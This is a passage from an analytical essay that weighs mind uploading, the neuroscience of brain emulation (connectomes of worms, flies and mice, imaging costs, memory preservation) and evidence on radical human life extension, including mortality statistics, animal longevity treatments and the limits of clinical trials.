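Olson thinks these puzzles about copies stem from a deeper problem. People are material things, and nobody can move a material thing merely by sending information about it. Kurzweil answers that a person is a pattern, like the one water makes as it rushes past rocks. Olson replies that patterns do not change. When someone moves chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs change but the square pattern does not become round. People do change, for example when they fall asleep, so a person can at most be a thing that has a pattern.

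This is a strong argument against moving a person by scanning. It is weaker against gradual uploading, because Olson accepts that a material thing can replace all its parts, though not all at once. To rule out the gradual case, he needs his further claim that we are organisms or brains, since a computer was never an embryo. He also doubts that anyone would defend gradual uploading alone, because they would have to explain why the speed of replacement matters so much.

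*Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* gives optimists a principled reason to accept gradual replacement of the brain and reject scanning. It bases the difference on immanent causation, the way a thing's earlier states bring about its own later ones. This also lets optimists avoid much of the objection from multiple copies, which *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* (2025) still describes as influential. It remains disputed whether a brain whose parts surgeons keep replacing is sustaining itself or being replaced by something else.

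Neuron-by-neuron replacement is also a remote prospect. Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, discusses an alternative from a researcher named Watanabe. He would join biological halves of a brain to artificial halves through an artificial version of the fibres that connect the two halves of a brain. If consciousness merged across the connection, the artificial halves might later carry on alone. This could keep consciousness continuous without millions of tiny operations, but it involves splitting a brain, so it raises Parfit's question again.

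### Why behaviour is enough for the route to AI

Most of these objections do not undermine the central claim, because an emulation needs only the right behaviour to serve as a route to advanced AI. If a laboratory emulated a skilled AI researcher, the emulation could plan experiments and find errors in code even if it felt nothing and the original researcher had not survived. Branching raises problems for personal identity, but it would be useful to the laboratory, which could run a thousand copies without needing to know which was the original.

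Pigliucci's two objections therefore have different consequences. An emulated researcher would work just as well even if he is right that a simulated mind would not be conscious, just as simulated photosynthesis produces no sugar. But if his other objection is right, and silicon cannot do what neurons do, the emulation may not behave like a researcher at all. Mind uploading could then fail as a route to AI, though other routes would remain open.

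Consciousness and identity matter much more for the people who would live alongside such machines. Chalmers sees four possible futures for them: extinction, isolation, life as inferiors, or becoming superintelligent themselves. He prefers the last, which he thinks would probably mean giving up the biological brain in the long run. If uploads are unconscious or are other people, anyone who gave up their brain to upload would die, though the intelligence explosion would still continue.

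## Evidence from neuroscience on brain emulation

Chalmers's main argument that there will be AI assumes that engineers can emulate a brain, and mind uploading also depends on this. In *Functional tests to guide complex “fidelity“ tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) see no fundamental reason why a computer could not simulate an individual human brain so closely that it behaved just like the original. In practice, neuroscientists are a long way from this, mainly because they lack data.

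### What an emulation requires

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the right outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes as the brain. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out. An emulation would have the person's memory of the event, or none if the person had forgotten it.

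Building an emulation requires a map of the brain's connections (a connectome), measurements of how its neurons and the synapses that connect them behave, and a working computer model, preferably with a real or virtual body. To make the map, researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The measurements have to come from a living brain. Researchers often use molecules that glow when a neuron is active, but most such recordings are too slow to catch single electrical pulses.

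| Animal | Neurons | Connections mapped | Most neurons recorded at once | What models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | about 300 | All, in several animals | About half | Simple movement |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, corrections under way | About 80 percent | Eye movements, holding position in a current |
| Adult fruit fly | over 125,000 in the brain | Whole brain, in both sexes | Tens of thousands | Parts of feeding and grooming |
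| Mouse | tens of millions | About a cubic millimetre of cortex | About a million | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre, 0.00007 percent of the brain | Tiny samples from patients | Tests of computing capacity with simplified neurons |

Computing hardware is the smallest of these problems. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified model of a whole mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would fit on four to seven leading AI chips from 2025, although passing signals between the chips fast enough is harder.

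Recording neural activity is probably the hardest part of brain emulation. Researchers can take as long as they need to image dead tissue, but physical limits may prevent them from ever recording every neuron in a large living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose using small animals to learn how to infer a neuron's behaviour from its structure, then applying the method to mammals, but nobody yet knows how to make that inference reliably.

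### Why the roundworm's wiring was not enough

In 1986, John White and colleagues published the connectome of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand with coloured pens. Forty years later, nobody has a faithful emulation of the worm.

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not what a signal does when it arrives. If a circuit has ten connections and nobody knows whether each one excites or inhibits the next neuron, the same diagram fits 1,024 different circuits. The worm C. elegans has about 5,000 chemical synapses. Modellers also need the strength of each connection and how quickly each neuron reacts. The most precise way to measure these properties is to cut a worm open, hold it still and record from one or a few cells at a time.

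Some signals do not follow the wiring. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, molecules that can carry signals between neurons with no synapse connecting them. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated individual neurons while recording from others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took different routes from those expected from the anatomy, because neurons also signal outside the synapses. Up to half of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age and sex, and White's original map combined parts of several animals.

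OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, built a virtual worm that can crawl. Its simulated neurons drive the body, but the body sends nothing back to them. BAAIWorm, from 2024, added this feedback, and its worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. The model includes only 136 neurons, and its designers checked their neuron models against recordings from five. They then had a program adjust the synapses until the network's overall activity resembled that of real worms. Many different synapse settings might produce similar activity, so the virtual worm could move correctly even if its synapses don't match a real worm's.

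Simeon and colleagues left out most of the biology and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. If accuracy keeps improving with more data at the same rate, predicting two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The worm is strong evidence that a connectome alone is not enough for an emulation. It is weaker evidence that emulation is impossible, because the tools for activating and recording many neurons are recent and, by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate, fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

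### The "uploaded" fruit fly

Models based on wiring alone have achieved more in the fruit fly. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the whole adult brain in which each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection. According to the paper's summary, quoted by Futurism, activating the model's sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons accurately predicted which neurons respond to tastes and are necessary for a fly to start feeding. That is impressive for such a simple model, but feeding is an instinct that flies share, so the result doesn't show that a connectome preserves what one particular fly has learned.

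In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) announced in March that his company, Eon Systems, had used this kind of brain model to control a virtual body. He claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for the fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

The 2024 paper supports a much narrower claim than Andregg's. Its model had no body, and the results Futurism quotes concern which neurons take part in feeding. A percentage for "behavior accuracy" means little without a list of the behaviours tested and a comparison with real flies. Andregg says the model contains only the connections, their strengths, a map of which neurons excite and which inhibit, and the simple firing rule. It therefore leaves out learning and the chemical signals that matter so much in the worm.

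*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that Eon combined existing models of the fly's brain and body, apparently without a model of the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In a real fly, the nerve cord helps turn the brain's commands into coordinated leg movements, so something else had to do this in Eon's fly. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon, had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies responded to Eon's announcement by calling for agreed definitions and tests of success.

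Two weeks later, another group showed that a moving body is a poor test. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how the group used deep learning to train a network based on the roundworm's connectome to control a virtual fly. Worms have no legs, so the training must have supplied much of the skill. Eon used the fly's own wiring, but a video of its fly moving can't show how much that wiring contributed. A more informative test would be to silence the same neurons in the model and in real flies, then compare how their behaviour changes.

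### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues came close to obtaining both in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025). They recorded about 76,000 neurons in a mouse while it watched videos, then cut the same piece of brain into nearly 28,000 slices. Software detected 524 million synapses in images of the slices.

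The sample measured 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 millimetres, or 0.93 cubic millimetres. If a human brain has a volume of 1.4 million cubic millimetres, it is about 1.5 million times as large:

| | Mouse sample | Human brain, in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 2 petabytes (2 million gigabytes) | 3 million petabytes, or 3 zettabytes |
| Imaging | 5 microscopes for 6 months | 380,000 microscopes for 10 years |

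This assumes the same microscopes, the same resolution (about 4 nanometres on slices 40 nanometres thick) and no compression. Zanichelli and colleagues give a similar range, 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. The best compression methods they describe shrink such images up to 128-fold, which would reduce 3 zettabytes to about 23,000 petabytes.

Correcting the tracing would be even slower by current methods. By September 2024 the mouse project had made more than a million corrections, but only 1,433 of its 84,035 separately traced neurons had corrected axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. Each axon needs 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time worker can make 400 to 600 a week. At one week per neuron, correcting a human brain would take about 1.7 billion person-years.

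Optimists therefore rely on automation, which has already helped a great deal. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 in the original worm project to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. The latest AI tracing methods have reduced some important kinds of error at least tenfold. Expansion microscopy may also help by swelling the tissue until synapses are visible under a light microscope. It can label molecules that electron microscopes don't show, and mark each neuron with a molecular barcode so that software can match its separated pieces.

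At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would still cost $8.6 trillion. For the total to drop to $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to about one cent. The cost has halved roughly every five years since 1986, and at that pace it would take another 70 years to reach one cent. Better AI could shorten this considerably, but $100 is probably too low a starting point because human neurons are larger and more intricate than those of a fish larva.

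Even with a complete map, researchers would still face the problem that modellers of the worm faced. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* presents a neural network, trained on the responses of mouse neurons to videos, that predicts features of a neuron's structure from its activity. To emulate a human brain, researchers would have to do the reverse and infer activity from structure, for billions of neurons that nobody had recorded.

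### Whether a preserved brain keeps its memories

Some people hope to have their brains preserved until uploading is possible. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists about whether this could work in principle. Respondents had to imagine an animal's brain that had been preserved under ideal conditions, first chemically fixed and then stored at low temperature.

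The median respondent gave a 41 percent chance that such a brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, though answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. About 70 percent agreed that memories consist mainly of connections and their strengths, but respondents disagreed on how much finer detail someone would need to read.

The survey also asked about an emulation that reproduces how the animal's long-term memory affects its behaviour. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of success was 40 percent using the preserved structure and recordings from other members of the species, and 62 percent with recordings from the same animal before it died. They thought an emulation was as likely as not by about 2045 for a roundworm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

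Only 12 percent of the invited memory specialists and 7 percent of the other invited neuroscientists took part. Kendziorra is affiliated with the European Biostasis Foundation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book in favour of abolishing death. However, the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited how many people joined because they liked the idea of brain preservation. The memory specialists were less optimistic about decoding memories, with a median of 30 percent against 50 percent for the others, but that difference could be due to chance.

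There is good evidence that long-term memories do not depend on continuous brain activity. *Structural brain preservation* cites operations in which surgeons cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, without much effect on memory or personality afterwards. But these patients' brains restart with their own chemistry intact, so the operations do not show that a computer could restart a chemically fixed brain. Roundworms have also kept learned behaviour after being frozen and revived. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, a 2026 paper that shares an author with the worm study, acknowledges that nobody has independently replicated that study.

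### Emulation as a route to superintelligence

Advocates have hoped for a human emulation much sooner than 2125. Anders Sandberg, who helped write a 2008 roadmap for the field, estimated a 50% chance of one by 2064. Mandelbaum (2022) thinks in *Everything and more* that such optimism depends on the connectome containing nearly everything that matters.

The connectome leaves out chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, which can change how a neuron works. A drug can make someone calm or excited within minutes, probably without altering any connections. If such details matter, engineers will have to copy the brain at a much finer level. Mandelbaum argues that emulation would then lose its main attraction, the prospect of copying a brain without understanding it.

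He also doubts that uploads would do any work. If consciousness depends on biology, an upload might feel nothing, and he suspects that wanting something requires feeling. A billion uploads with no motivation would discover nothing, and engineers who had copied a brain without understanding it would not know how to give the uploads goals.

The objection about chemicals is strong against an emulation built from a connectome alone, and the worm experiments support it. It is weaker against Zanichelli and colleagues' programme, which includes collecting molecular data. The argument about motivation adds little, because an emulated researcher needs only to behave as the original would, which includes starting work. If it doesn't start, the engineers have left out something that makes the original start, perhaps a chemical.

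Mandelbaum concludes that emulation is at best no more compelling than other routes to superintelligence. Hanson, in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, objects that the comparison is vague because the paper never discusses the other routes. Progress in machine learning has since made the comparison much easier. The AI systems that now write most of Anthropic's code are not copies of anyone's brain, and laboratories can keep improving them without a connectome. Brain emulation currently depends more on AI than the reverse, because AI does much of the tracing that has made connectomes cheaper.

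## Evidence on radical life extension

People who doubt that they would survive as an upload may still hope that medicine will keep their bodies alive much longer. Demographers have measured how fast human lifespans are increasing, biologists have tested treatments on animals, and a few trials have begun in people.

### What population records show

In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), the demographer Jay Olshansky and three colleagues studied death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and eight countries with very long-lived populations: Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. They measured life expectancy at birth, which is how long newborns would live on average if death rates stayed as they were in the year of birth. They defined "radical life extension" as a rise in life expectancy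 of about 0.3 years every year. This definition is much easier to meet than one requiring people to commonly outlive today's oldest people.

Even so, most of these populations missed it. According to *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article from a nonprofit that supports longevity research, gains had slowed markedly since 1990, though Hong Kong and South Korea did slightly better than the rest. On average, 5.1 percent of girls and 1.8 percent of boys born recently were expected to reach 100. Raising women's life expectancy from 88 to 89 would require a 20.3 percent cut in death rates, and raising men's from 82 to 83 would require a 9.5 percent cut. A life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most major causes of death.

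Olshansky told TIME (2024) that he and his colleagues predicted such a slowdown in 1990, so the prediction came before the data. His critics mostly accept the data but object to the title. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to defeat ageing, said the paper shows only that large gains need breakthroughs, and gives no basis for calling breakthroughs implausible. In Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), the biologist William Mair adds that nobody was using treatments meant to slow ageing during those years. Olshansky and his colleagues themselves wrote that the limits "are not brick walls".

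The critics are right that death rates from 1990 to 2019 are good evidence of what treating one disease after another can achieve, but almost none of what a drug that slows ageing itself could do.

Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, used six methods to predict how long people born between 1939 and 2000 will live in 23 rich countries. For people born from 1900 to 1938, life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years with each birth year. At that pace, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. The six methods instead give gains of 0.22 to 0.29 years, a slowdown of 37 to 52 percent, and none of the generations studied is predicted to reach an average of 100.

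In Switzerland, Andrade and colleagues trace 54 percent of the slowdown to death rates among children under five, which are already so low that they can't fall much further. Falling death rates after age 60 added 0.11 years per birth year in the earlier period and add 0.09 in the forecast, so progress against deaths in old age slows only slightly. The forecast therefore gives little reason to think that ageing has become harder to treat. It does show that continuing the twentieth century's trend can't produce very long lives, because much of that trend came from saving children.

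### How far death rates would have to fall

The yearly risk of death rises exponentially from early middle age, a pattern that the actuary Benjamin Gompertz found in 1825. Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2019), in *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors*, put the doubling time at about eight years. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits a curve to data for American men in 2010–2019 that implies a doubling time of 8.2 years.

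If the risk doubles every eight years, halving it at every age gives a 78-year-old the risk that a 70-year-old had before. Everyone's risk then runs eight years behind, so adults live about eight years longer. Each further halving adds another eight:

| Death rates at every age | Reduction | Years of life added |
|---|---|---|
| One-half of today's | 50 percent | 8 |
| One-quarter | 75 percent | 16 |
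| One-eighth | 87.5 percent | 24 |
| One-sixteenth | 94 percent | 32 |
| One-thirty-second | 97 percent | 40 |

Adding forty years to life expectancy would therefore require a 32-fold cut in death rates. By the same rule, adding one year requires a cut of about 8 percent. That is close to Olshansky's figure for men but less than half his figure for women, so the rule may well be too optimistic.

Slowing ageing would make the risk of death rise more slowly with age. In a population where half of the people die by 86, half would live to about 126 if their risk after age 30 doubled every 16 years instead of every eight. Halving the pace of ageing from age 30 would therefore add the same forty years as a 32-fold cut in death rates, which is why biologists such as Mair want to treat ageing rather than one disease at a time. *Hacking Aging* notes that no law of nature requires the risk of death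 to rise exponentially, and that it can also rise very slowly, stay constant or fall with age.

The same arithmetic gives the fall in death rates needed for longevity escape velocity, a gain of at least one year of remaining life per year. A person's risk of death rises by about 9 percent with each year of age. To cancel that rise, death rates at every age must fall by about 8 percent a year, halving every eight years for as long as the escape lasts. European life expectancy rose by 0.15 years a year between 2011 and 2019, according to *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021*. By the eight-year rule, that corresponds to death rates falling by only 1.3 percent a year.

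The leading places do better, but not by nearly enough. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, compared 450 regions of Western Europe:

| Regions, 2010–2019 | Men: days gained per year | Women: days gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all regions | 65 | 40 |
| Tenth of regions with the longest lives | 77 | 44 |
| Region with the longest lives | 96 | 48 |
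| Needed for escape velocity | 365 | 365 |

Life expectancy in the leading regions has risen at a fairly steady rate since the 1990s, which Bonnet and colleagues take as a sign that it can keep rising. But even the fastest of these gains is about a quarter of the rate that escape velocity requires, and nothing in the records suggests that gains will approach that rate by 2030, the date Kurzweil has given.

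Advocates can answer that progress will come in jumps. *Escape Velocity* (de Grey 2004) starts from a radio debate in which the biologist David Sinclair expected medicine to lengthen life by perhaps 30 percent at most. The bioethicist Leon Kass replied that modest successes in science often lead to much larger ones, and de Grey sided with Kass. A 60-year-old who gains 20 years from one treatment has 20 more years in which researchers may find the next. The argument is coherent, and the slow gains of the past do not refute it, but it requires a first treatment that works, followed by others that arrive in time and deal with whatever kills people next.

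### Whether human life has a maximum length

The longest-lived person on record is Jeanne Calment, a Frenchwoman who died in 1997 aged 122 years and 164 days. In 2016 Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg argued that human life has a natural limit, partly because the age of the oldest person to die each year had stopped rising.

Belzile, Davison and colleagues (2021), in *Is there a cap on longevity?*, consider that method flawed. The highest age in any year depends on how many very old people there are and which deaths the records include. For example, the French data end in 2017, so they could not include anyone born in 1910 who lived past 108. A chart of the highest age by year of birth therefore slopes downwards even if nothing about ageing has changed.

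After correcting for this, Belzile and colleagues find that the risk of death stops rising by about age 109. From then on, a person has a roughly even chance of surviving each further year. Any maximum lifespan probably lies above 130, and the data are also consistent with there being no maximum. Even without a maximum, a 110-year-old would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 130 and about a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching 150.

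Milholland, Dong and Vijg (2018), in *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit*, reply that such odds amount to a limit in practice. The two sides hardly disagree about people who receive no treatment against ageing, since Belzile and colleagues also think a record age of 130 is unlikely.

Researchers also dispute whether the levelling-off is real. Gavrilov and Gavrilova think it comes from errors in recorded ages. For example, one in 100 people recorded as 100 years old might really be 80. If 40 percent of the real centenarians die each year, but only 7 percent of the younger people do, the younger people will make up nearly half of those still alive at a recorded age of 110, and the death rate will look much too low. When Gavrilov and Gavrilova checked 930 American records, they could not confirm 17 percent of the ages at 105, or 35 percent at 109 and over. Once they removed the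 doubtful cases, the risk of death kept rising with age.

Newman (2018) used simulations in *Plane inclinations* to show that rare errors in recorded ages could also produce the levelling-off in death rates that another group had found in Italy. Wachter (2018) replied in *Hypothetical errors and plateaus* that Newman's model implies implausibly high error rates at extreme ages. He added that Italy's system of birth registration rules out such clerical errors for people over 110, whose birth certificates researchers have collected. Gavrilov and Gavrilova still doubt the Italian records for ages 105 to 109.

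Whether the risk of death keeps rising or levels off at extreme ages would matter to theories of ageing, but very little to the prospects for radical life extension. Belzile and colleagues explain that a risk that rises forever does not by itself imply a maximum age. A constant 50% risk of dying each year, meanwhile, leaves people only about 1.4 more years on average. Either way, few people will live far beyond 110 unless a treatment changes how they age.

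*Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* (Efimov, Fedotov and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long people could live if medicine stopped every part of ageing except somatic mutations, which are changes in the DNA of body cells that build up with age and are very hard to reverse. In the model, people keep the death rate of a 30-year-old except when mutations kill too many cells in a vital organ. Without the mutations, half of the population would live another 1,759 years. With them, the figure falls to between 146 and 194 years, mainly because the brain and heart can't replace lost cells as the liver can.

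This is a rough estimate for a hypothetical treatment. The model includes cell deaths caused by mutations but leaves out the cancers that mutations cause, which might shorten life further. It also leaves out large-scale cell replacement, which might lengthen life. If the estimate is right, it is evidence against Kurzweil's hope that people will live as long as they want, but not against doubling today's lifespans.

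### Treatments that lengthen animals' lives

The best-tested treatments are eating less and taking rapamycin, a drug that doctors use to suppress the immune system after kidney transplants. *Rapamycin, Not Metformin, Mirrors Dietary Restriction-Driven Lifespan Extension in Vertebrates* (Ivimey-Cook, Sultanova and Maklakov, 2025) combined 911 results from 167 papers on eight species. On average, dietary restriction lengthened life by about 19 percent and rapamycin by about 23 percent. The effect of metformin, a diabetes drug, was smaller and might be zero. In one experiment a low dose helped male mice, but according to *A Critical Review of the Evidence That Metformin Is a Putative Anti-Aging Drug*, another group could not repeat the result, and ten times the dose shortened life by 14.4 percent.

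Rapamycin can extend the lives of mice even when treatment starts late. In mice that received it from 20 months of age, median lifespan rose by 11 percent in males and 15 percent in females (*Sex differences in pharmacological interventions and their effects on lifespan and healthspan*). Dietary restriction can also extend their lives. In one experiment, 79 of 192 female mice that received 40 percent less food lived to about two and a half years, compared with 26 of 192 that ate freely (*Longitudinal Fragility Phenotyping Predicts Lifespan and Age-Associated Morbidity*).

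Animals vary widely around these averages. *Reevaluation of the effect of dietary restriction on different recombinant inbred lines* describes four strains of mice in which the same diet's effect on median lifespan ranged from a 50 percent gain to a 22 percent loss. Genetically mixed animals also don't always respond as inbred ones do. Regular fasting lengthened the lives of mixed female mice but not of inbred ones (*Genetic regulation of fasting-induced longevity effects*). The pattern may be reversed in killifish. Žák and Reichard (2025) saw no significant benefit in a mixed strain (*Neither caloric nor protein restriction increases the male lifespan*), though inbred laboratory strains usually respond strongly. People are genetically mixed, and doctors can't yet predict which of them would benefit.

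Partial cell reprogramming is newer and more ambitious. It briefly activates genes that can turn adult cells back into stem cells, in the hope of making old cells younger without changing what kind of cell they are. In 2024 Carolina Cano Macip and colleagues reported that it had more than doubled the median remaining life of very old mice, aged 124 weeks, from about 9 weeks to about 18. But that adds only about 7 percent to the whole lifespan, less than rapamycin does. A cancer biologist who co-wrote *Self-Giving and Reflections on Life Extension* doubts that the method could let people live as long as they like without serious side effects.

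Evolution also gives a reason to expect smaller effects in people. Mair explains that many animals respond to hunger by delaying reproduction and maintaining their bodies, which helps them outlive a famine. A famine may last about as long for a mouse as for a person, but six extra months are a fifth of a mouse's life and less than 1 percent of a human one, so people may have evolved a much weaker response. This is only an inference, because nobody has measured the effect of food restriction over whole human lives.

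Even if rapamycin's average effect carried over in full to humans, someone who would have died at 85 would live to about 105. That would be a major medical advance, but it would still fall short of the 122 years Jeanne Calment lived. Biologists have achieved larger gains in simpler animals, such as nearly doubling a worm's lifespan by silencing a single gene, but nothing comparable in a long-lived mammal.

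### Trials in people

No trial has shown that any treatment slows ageing enough to lengthen human life. Mair said in 2024 that a definitive answer on eating less would require a lifespan study of hundreds of people, which is not feasible. Mair also said that fasting trials had not produced definitive data. Efimov and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that "actual longevity therapies are yet to appear".

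The trials reported so far were short and did not measure lifespan. In an American trial called CALERIE, 220 healthy adults either ate normally or tried to eat 25 percent less for two years, and the dieters managed about 12 percent. In a later analysis of chemical marks on the volunteers' DNA, one measure suggested that the dieters were ageing 2 to 3 percent more slowly, but two others showed no effect. A 48-week trial of low-dose rapamycin, published in 2025, looked mainly at safety and body composition. In January 2026 the company Life Biosciences said that American regulators had cleared a first human trial of partial reprogramming, in patients with diseases of the optic nerve. Success could save patients' sight but would provide little evidence about how long they live.

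### Whether AI could shorten the wait

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a 2024 essay that AI could speed all of this up. He imagined millions of copies of an AI more capable than a Nobel laureate, which would design and direct experiments as well as analyse data. Much of the progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which gifted researchers might have made years earlier. He guessed that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He suggested that this might double the human lifespan to about 150, after which people might reach escape velocity, though he did not guarantee that biology allows it.

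Amodei supported the figure of 150 by noting that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century. He conceded that slowing ageing would take different methods from preventing early deaths. That concession removes most of the support, because saving children cannot double life expectancy again. He also cited drugs that lengthen rats' maximum lifespan by 25 to 50 percent, well above the averages that Ivimey-Cook and colleagues found.

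His argument about pace is stronger, and it already allows for some delay. He was very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and each depends on earlier ones. The objection is that treatments for ageing take longer to test than anything else in medicine. An AI can design a drug in an afternoon, but nobody can know before 2146 whether someone who takes it at 30 in 2026 will live to 150.

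Amodei replied that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work, and that highly effective ones, such as the COVID-19 vaccines, can pass much faster. Whether this helps depends on how a treatment against ageing works. About 2 percent of volunteers aged 70 die each year. If a treatment halved their risk of death at once, a trial with 2,000 people in each group could expect about 41 deaths without it and 21 with it in the first year, enough to suggest a real benefit. If the treatment instead made the risk double every 16 years rather than every eight, it would reduce the risk by only 4 percent after one year and 16 percent after four. A trial would need about 10,000 people in each group for five years, with some 1,180 deaths in one and 1,060 in the other, to give a comparably clear result. Trials could therefore quickly show the benefit of a treatment that reverses ageing, but not of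 one that only slows it, even though slowing it from age 30 might add forty years.

Researchers can shorten trials by counting new diseases as well as deaths. Even so, the organisers of a proposed metformin trial planned to follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for six years. Amodei thought reliable markers of ageing might be the most important thing researchers lack. If a blood test could show within months that someone was ageing more slowly, researchers could try dozens of treatments in the time one trial takes now.

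Such tests exist, but *The Gompertz Law emerges naturally from the inter-dependencies between sub-components* notes that biological age still has no precise, generally accepted definition. This is a problem because different markers can give different answers about the same people, as they did for the CALERIE volunteers. A marker that predicts death in untreated people can also mislead researchers about a drug, just as dyeing grey hair removes a sign of age without lengthening life. To find out which markers to trust, researchers need at least one treatment that changes both the marker and the death rate, and they have to wait for the deaths. AI might help by finding better markers in old medical records, or by testing them in mice, which live only a few years. Once a marker is established, later trials could be much shorter, but the trials needed to establish it would still be long.

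Patients may not wait for proof, and regulators might approve a treatment based on a marker alone. Many people could then be taking anti-ageing drugs within a few years of an intelligence explosion, without knowing whether the drugs worked.

Life extension is a predicted result of the central claim and contributes nothing to AI research, so step one could be true even if nobody ever lived past 122. Slow trials are evidence against the fastest versions of step two, in which machines remake human life within months. They are much weaker evidence against a transformation over several decades, because the trials would have time to finish.
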